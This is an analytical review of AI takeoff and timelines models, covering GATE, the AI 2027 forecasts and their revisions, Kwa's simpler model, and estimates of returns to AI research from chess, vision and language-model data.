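Epoch AI's general reply is that some critics find GATE too aggressive and others too conservative, and that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would amount to choosing the answer. The second point is fair, but the first is weaker than it looks because the criticisms concern different things and could both be right. Greenblatt thinks AI itself could improve much faster than in GATE, while Benzell and Fradkin think output would respond much more slowly.

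### Three rules for spending

Spending is the part of takeoff speed that people can change fastest, and modellers handle it in quite different ways.

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment grows steadily until AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investors then "wake up" to what AI is worth, and investment starts growing faster. In the simulations behind *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the date of this wake-up varies from run to run. GATE has no wake-up because its planner foresees the payoff from the start. The AI Futures Project's models use a forecast of compute and staff as an input, and this forecast doesn't respond to anything AI does in the simulation.

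A small example shows the effect on takeoff. Suppose the largest training run must grow by 3 OOMs before AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 4 more before it can do all of them. Better chips and algorithms contribute 0.4 OOMs a year at first, and 0.8 once AI can do 20% of tasks and helps with the research. Spending can rise at most a hundredfold, or 2 OOMs, above today's level. It follows one of these paths:

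- On a fixed path, it grows by 0.2 OOMs a year (58%) throughout.
- With a wake-up, it grows by 0.1 OOMs a year (26%) until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by 0.6 (fourfold) until it reaches the limit.
- An optimising planner raises it a hundredfold in the first year.

| Spending rule | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 years |
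| Wake-up | Year 6 | Year 9.25 | 3.25 years |
| Optimising planner | Year 2.5 | Year 7.5 | 5 years |

The planner reaches full automation first but has the slowest takeoff, because its spending growth happens before takeoff begins. The wake-up rule gives the latest dates and the fastest takeoff, because most of the extra money arrives during takeoff. A rule that makes AI arrive sooner can therefore also give people more time to react once AI starts doing much of the work. This order isn't guaranteed, because Davidson's wake-up comes at 6% of tasks, so some of the surge in spending would fall before the 20% mark, and GATE's adjustment costs spread the planner's spending over several years. With the uncertainty add-on, GATE's planner also behaves more like Davidson's investors, holding some money back until AI has been shown to work.

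### What AI companies have spent

Actual spending has followed none of these paths exactly. The filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft add up to about $150 billion of capital spending in 2023 and $230 billion in 2024. For later years, Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives figures for the five largest cloud companies, partly from a working paper's estimates:

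| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2023 (four companies) | 150 |
| 2024 (four companies) | 230 |
| 2025 | 380 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the increase. Between 2023 and 2026 the total grew by about 70% (0.23 OOMs) a year. That is slightly faster than the fixed path in the example and much slower than its wake-up. The 2026 estimate is about 0.7% of world output, compared with 24% in GATE's first year.

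Revenue has grown faster, but from a much lower base. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025.

Investors have responded in the way Davidson's wake-up rule describes, with investment estimated to double in 2026, but it is harder to say whether AI had reached the rule's trigger, the ability to readily perform 6% of cognitive tasks. Those tasks correspond to roughly $3 trillion of work a year, over a hundred times OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. Revenue is a poor guide, though, because customers pay less than the work is worth and Davidson counts tasks that AI could readily do even if nobody has deployed it yet. Most likely, companies began the build-up before AI had earned anything close to its cost, because they expected it to do so later. Like GATE's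 planner, they invested in anticipation of returns, though with far less money and certainty.

### Chips, power and finance

Chip production limits how quickly spending can increase compute. If a budget doubles within a year, part of the increase must go to higher prices or to orders for later delivery. Capital spending then grows faster than effective compute, and a model that converts dollars to chips at a fixed price and without delay will predict too fast a takeoff.

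Electricity barely features in GATE. The only physical limit on its chip stock is how much heat the Earth can shed, which allows 10^38 operations a year, ten orders of magnitude above the starting stock. Epoch AI lists power supply as something to add to the model. Real companies will run short of power long before they reach the heat limit. According to Friar, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Five more years at that pace would take OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

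Financing could run short sooner. The 2027 estimate is about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States, so two more doublings would bring it to about three quarters unless total investment grew too. The investment must also earn a return. The spending from 2024 to 2027 would leave about $2 trillion of equipment. If that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and investors want a 15% annual return on top, it would have to earn about $800 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI's revenue, which was $20 billion at the end of 2025, would have to keep tripling each year for more than three years to reach that alone.

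None of the three spending rules allows for investors losing confidence. GATE's planner has no lenders and can't go bankrupt, Davidson's investors stay convinced of AI's potential once they recognise it, and a fixed path continues regardless of revenue. In the fixed-path example, takeoff would last five years instead of four if spending stopped growing once AI could do 20% of tasks, and longer still if spending fell.

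## The models behind AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by December 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with two quantitative forecasts, one of when AI would take over a leading company's coding and the other of how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. Neither forecast covers where the money would come from, which is GATE's main subject. Both have since been revised several times, with the dates moving later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

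### Two routes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the best public AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. They assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months of the whole record since 2019 and the 3.5 months of the latest data. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, because the skills that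 carry someone through a one-month project may nearly suffice for a two-month one. On these figures alone, the wait from March 2025 would be:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than the public does. It also shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding up research.

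The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has compared people and AI. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches the level of the best humans in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what an AI at that level would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take. Lifland's central guesses included 18 months for longer tasks, 7 for cost and speed, 6 for working without ready-made tests and 3 for handling large codebases. With the smaller gaps, his total is about 42 months. Jurkovic's total is 33 months, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who also took part, arrived at 75.

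After allowing for factors the models left out, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. The scenario's date of 2027 was among the most likely single years but earlier than all three medians. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which explains its forecast, FutureSearch cites the difficulty of dividing a project among a team of agents and recombining their results. It also warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

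### One step of the takeoff forecast

The second forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path from there to superintelligence into three steps. The first leads from the coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at every part of AI research. The second leads to a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human researcher, and the third to superintelligence in every field. For each step, they guess how long people would take without AI's help and divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

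For the first step, they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise they expected people alone to need about 4 years. With a superhuman coder, research would go 5 times as fast. The coding itself might go a hundred times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. By the end of the step research would go 25 times as fast. Dividing 4 years by 5 gives nearly ten months, which is too long, and dividing by 25 gives two months, which is too short. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each bit of progress, the step takes

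4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.40 years

or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which includes the 15% chance of no wait at all, has a median of 0.3 years. The same formula gives roughly the right length for the whole takeoff:

| Step | Years without AI | Speed-up, start to end | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 |
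| To superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |
| Total | 118 | | 0.86 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median is about a year. The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the same work would take humans alone well over a century, so the forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. For research to go 250 times as fast, everything that AI can't accelerate must have taken up less than 0.4% of the original time. The evidence for such speed-ups consists of the forecasters' reasoning and surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The estimates of how long humans alone would take are hardly more certain, with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the last step running from 2.4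 years to a million.

### titotal's critique

Later in 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal reviewed the timelines model and its code, and mainly criticized the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 regardless of what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

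When doubling times shrink, the forecast date depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on the starting point. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive 27 months later than in the table with steady doubling times, but less than 4 months later with shrinking ones. With shrinking doubling times, even an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would reach that horizon before the end of 2028.

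titotal also plotted the model's curves against METR's past measurements and found a poor match. The steady version shows the difficulty. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, running it back six years puts the 2019 horizon at about a hundredth of a second, whereas METR's long-run trend puts it at about one second. Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen the shorter doubling time deliberately, because recent progress had been faster, but that left them relying on about a year of data.

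The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not represent the model's typical results. They dropped one argument for the shrinking doubling times, about the gap between public and internal AI systems. They also conceded that their RE-Bench forecasts clashed with their time-horizon forecasts and that perhaps the benchmark didn't belong in the model. But they kept the curve. The AI Futures Project argues that some future AI will outdo people at tasks of any length, at which point its time horizon is infinite. That is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but not to think that it had begun to bend by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

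Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025 after feedback, which moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December he and Jurkovic disclosed another mistake. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the research speed-up above one, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. If AI multiplies progress by 1.1 today and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the halfway value should be 1.87, but their code gave 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

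### Coding, taste and the loop afterwards

The AI Futures Model replaced both forecasts in December 2025. It uses one simulation, divided into three stages, to cover the period from the present to superintelligence. Its inputs are forecasts of the leading company's compute and staff.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder milestone. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. A slowdown in chip supply or hiring therefore delays the milestone, and faster software research brings it forward.

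In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once compute for experiments is the bottleneck, more code adds little, but better taste still makes each experiment more useful. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and the company no longer needs people for research.

The third stage is the feedback loop. Better taste makes software research more productive, better software raises effective compute, and more effective compute improves taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether this loop could accelerate with no help from extra chips or better coding, and calls that case a "taste-only singularity". Three quantities decide it:

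- how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one does
- how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Together they determine how long each doubling of the research speed-up takes relative to the one before. This ratio was about 0.7 in the 2025 takeoff forecast. With Lifland's median inputs to the new model it is 1.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last and taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take a little over three months at a ratio of 0.7 and 26 months at 1.2. The ratio is below one in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoffs in the model are faster than these ratios suggest because compute also grows. Lifland estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills, which is indirect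 evidence for the most important number in this stage. Kokotajlo called the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

### Five years later

With median inputs and shrinking doublings, the April 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
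|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item corrects two errors. The old model overestimated how useful AI would be on the way to the superhuman coder, partly because of the interpolation error. It also left out diminishing returns to software research. In effect β was zero, as in Solomonoff's equations, so if AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

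Most of the five-year change in the forecast came from fixing the model, and much less came from anything AI had failed to do during 2025. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 because he guessed that the model still had unknown errors and because of possible shortages of training data.

Within months, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI systems had kept to the fast trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of only one year, down from three, because Claude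 Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

### Extrapolating uplift

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted a better anchor for their forecasts than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they objected that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether a finite one would be enough, and that disagreement about the shape of the trend leads to vastly different dates. They added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives.

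Coding uplift allows a forecast with only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

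which leads to May 2028. The target matters little. The full model puts the uplift at the Automated Coder at 32, and using that figure adds less than four months. The other two numbers matter more. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. If uplift were only 1.2 in August, as it might be if the staff exaggerate, the date would be May 2029. A constant exaggeration of AI's contribution would cancel out of the doubling time, but a growing one would not.

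The forecasters modelled revenue by fitting the leading AI company's annualised sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Sales had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters then guessed what sales would be when an Automated Coder arrived. Because the forecast ties revenue to capability instead of the date, it can reflect a slowdown in data-centre construction.

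All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kokotajlo also drew support from comparing events with the original scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%.

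The August version also simulates the leading model's training run. Software discoveries now take effect only once a company has trained a model with them, the delay that Ord had said continuous equations leave out. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Their dates for the Automated Coder were:

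| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Thomas Kwa had already tested how much of this machinery the dates require. His model, which he built in about 15 hours, appeared in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and two equations:

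dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / [1 + (E/(C×S))^v]

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The factor 1/(1−f) comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further effective compute automates the rest.

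Kwa's model is deliberately cautious. It assumes that AI never automates quite 100% of tasks and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and it doesn't include research taste as a separate factor. Even so, in the median simulation AI can do 99% of AI research by late 2032.

Much of the progress in Kwa's model comes from growth in compute. At 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour, but Kwa's α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research speeds up only 1.6- to 5-fold. Effective compute starts out growing about 13-fold a year, from a 5-fold gain in software and a 2.6-fold gain in hardware. On Kwa's range for v, going from half the tasks to 99% takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which would take about three to seven and a half years at the starting pace. The date therefore depends most on v and β, and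 the other parameters have modest effects.

In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, Kwa found that changing one parameter, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. titotal's objection therefore applies here too, since this model has many more parts but its forecast is no less dependent on the shape of one curve.

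Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence than if the two models were independent, since he took his ranges largely from existing models and approximated the AI Futures Model's path for compute. The larger model's additional parameters describe what happens after AI takes over research. Kwa's model can't represent AI with better research taste than any human, so he offers it for forecasting dates and not the speed of takeoff.

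### The November 2026 revision

Both models could soon be checked against evidence from Anthropic. In their report on the company, METR's assessors estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the August model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

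Kwa's equations would not have done much better. With α at its maximum of 0.35, AI would have to do about 78% of research tasks to make software research 1.7 times as fast. He put the share for January 2026 at 25% to 50%, and it reaches 78% by November only with an extreme combination of inputs.

The forecasters responded in two ways. They extrapolated several recent trends directly, and they reran the model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The table gives the resulting medians for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones:

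| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first result comes later if we add the condition that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

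Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right, but here it discards more than 96% of the runs and keeps those with the most aggressive inputs. If the model missed the acceleration because of a structural flaw, the remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict later figures poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Several of the extrapolations also rely on the same reports from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be.

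In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the original scenario with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work and finds that the scenario's time horizons are more than a hundred times too long.

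Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI labour. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and he calculates that doubling this compute relative to trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also objects to treating general ability as the next milestone after automated AI research. An AI might do all of Anthropic's research and still lack the data to learn law or medicine, and METR's evidence, which comes from inside an AI company, doesn't address the step from AI research to other fields.

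## Estimating returns to AI research from historical data

Every model of a software intelligence explosion needs a value for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research over several years, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did nearly all the research. Most central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their ranges include 1, the value above which progress accelerates. The estimates differ partly because they cover different fields, but at least as much because researchers disagree about what counts as progress and effort.

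### Dividing one growth rate by another

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology, A, divided by the growth rate of research effort, R:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If algorithms double in efficiency 1.5 times a year while research effort doubles once a year, r is 1.5.

The formula requires steady growth, and AI research hasn't grown steadily. Suppose the true r is 1.5, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and research effort has long grown by 50% a year. Effort then starts growing 2.4-fold a year, about the rate at which leading AI companies have added staff since ChatGPT. Efficiency growth takes years to adjust, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth falls to 0.7 immediately after the change and is still only about 1.1 two years later.

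Steady growth causes a different problem. If technology and research effort both follow smooth upward trends, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β, called r, but can learn almost nothing about either exponent separately, and the sharpness of an acceleration depends on both. Erdil and colleagues found this in American data for 1948 to 2014, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. The 66 annual observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. Assuming that research effort matters at all, r is about 0.25, with a fairly small error. But the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect on productivity, because two series can rise together without one causing the other.

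### From chess to language models

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computation, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Testing didn't follow the same smooth trend as efficiency, so they could estimate λ (0.39) and β (0.48) separately. These give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

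Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given an estimate of 2.4. On the fitted exponents, however, 23% growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Much of the recorded progress must therefore have come from gains that were bound to slow down, or from one-off jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. The estimate from the fitted exponents is an imperfect guide to AI researchers, because it measures research input by experiments rather than people. Developers may also run more tests when improvements look likely, which could bias the result in either direction.

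Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for AI itself in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and output by existing estimates of average efficiency growth. An average has no year-by-year variation to fit, so they started with broad assumptions about the exponents and updated them on the little data available.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
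|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Paper counts miss much of the relevant work, however. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to computer vision research. So Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff after late 2022, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, respectively. With a weight of two thirds on compute, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency in the field grew about threefold. This gives an r of 0.96, half the estimate from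 paper counts for the same kind of AI. The measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. But if ideas from outside the leading companies seldom work at the scale of their models, leaving out academia has little effect on the estimate's accuracy.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. Published estimates range from under 10% a year to tenfold, depending on what they measure and at what scale. The table combines estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli. The last column shows what r would be if research effort grew 2.36-fold a year, Tadepalli's baseline for research staff. This column only illustrates how sensitive r is to the estimate of progress, since effort grew more slowly in the earlier years that some of the estimates cover.

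| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Initial training of small language models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training, average of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
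| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Some of these differences arise because the estimates cover different stages of training. An estimate that covers only initial training leaves out later stages, such as teaching a model to reason. The tenfold figure, from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI), covers all stages.

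The first three rows reflect a deeper disagreement. Their figures come from Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. A company that had kept its training runs small would have gained far less from the same research.

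A software intelligence explosion would take place on fixed hardware, so it matters whether better algorithms raise capability without more compute. Models usually assume that they do, with capability depending on A × T, algorithmic efficiency times training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100 under either formula. Making algorithms ten times better raises it to 1,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second. An AI company at that point under the second formula could not make its AI more capable with better algorithms until it got more chips.

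But the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. With compute growing every year, they had good reason to develop methods that work well in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they might find methods suited to a fixed amount. Data from a period of rapidly growing compute can't show how well that would work.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Even an r well above one might not produce an explosion if AI researchers have to wait for experiments. Whether it does depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above one, the usual condition on r applies. If σ is below one, a fixed amount of research compute eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances.

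If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is exactly one, a fixed supply of compute never stops progress altogether, but it raises the r needed for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. If only the remaining third can grow, r must exceed 3. The central estimates for chess, vision and language models are all well below that.

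Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much labour and compute AI companies buy. A company that wants the most research for its money should shift towards compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in relative wages leads to more than 1% more compute per employee, σ is above one. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and include headcounts, wages and the cost of renting chips.

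They got opposite answers from two versions of the same equation:

- In the first, research combines labour with raw compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can readily replace compute.
- In the second, research combines labour with experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. This gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then be useless without extra experiments.

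The results diverge because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A growing share suggests that an input is replacing something else if its price is falling, but that nothing can replace it if its price is rising.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024,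 which would be nine times as much as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would cancel out of the regression only if it were the same every year. The first estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

Choosing between the equations requires knowing whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many. That would speed up research, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales,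 but they call the overall evidence mixed.

### Two returns instead of one

In October 2026 Tadepalli proposed replacing the single r with two. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into tasks that don't substitute well for one another. An explosion then requires both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency on those tasks to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

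If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does more and more work on the tasks it has already mastered, and the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves quickly, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. This approach has the advantage of not starting from full automation. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and the outcome depends on how fast that share shrinks.

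The efficiency return is simply the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of research staff. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and research staff doubles 1.24 times, so the return is 1.07. He measures efficiency mainly by the cost of running a model rather than training it, because running costs determine how many AI systems a company can afford to use as researchers.

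The capability return is new. Nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. He also assumes that the hours people spend on longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which he puts at 60%. The calculation has four steps:

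1. Time horizons have doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to better software, or about 1.28 doublings a year. The rest came from more training compute, which an explosion on fixed hardware wouldn't have.
2. At 60% per doubling, the share of work that only people can do halves about 1.7 times a year.
3. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, each halving raises the ceiling on research output by about 2.6 doublings. The ceiling therefore doubles about 4.3 times a year.
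4. Dividing by the 1.24 yearly doublings of research staff gives a capability return of 3.45.

The 60% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from 96 METR tasks with measured human times, and only the 15 that take longer than four hours determine the estimate. METR also designed these tasks as tests and had to pay people to complete them, which gave it a reason to avoid long ones. Very long projects probably take up a larger share of the hours in real AI research, so each doubling of the horizon would automate less of it. Fitting the distribution to all tasks over one hour lowers the figure to about 30% and the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above one but by a much smaller margin.

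### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% range | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The returns to efficiency and capability both exceed one in 49% of draws, producing an explosion. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37% of draws, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

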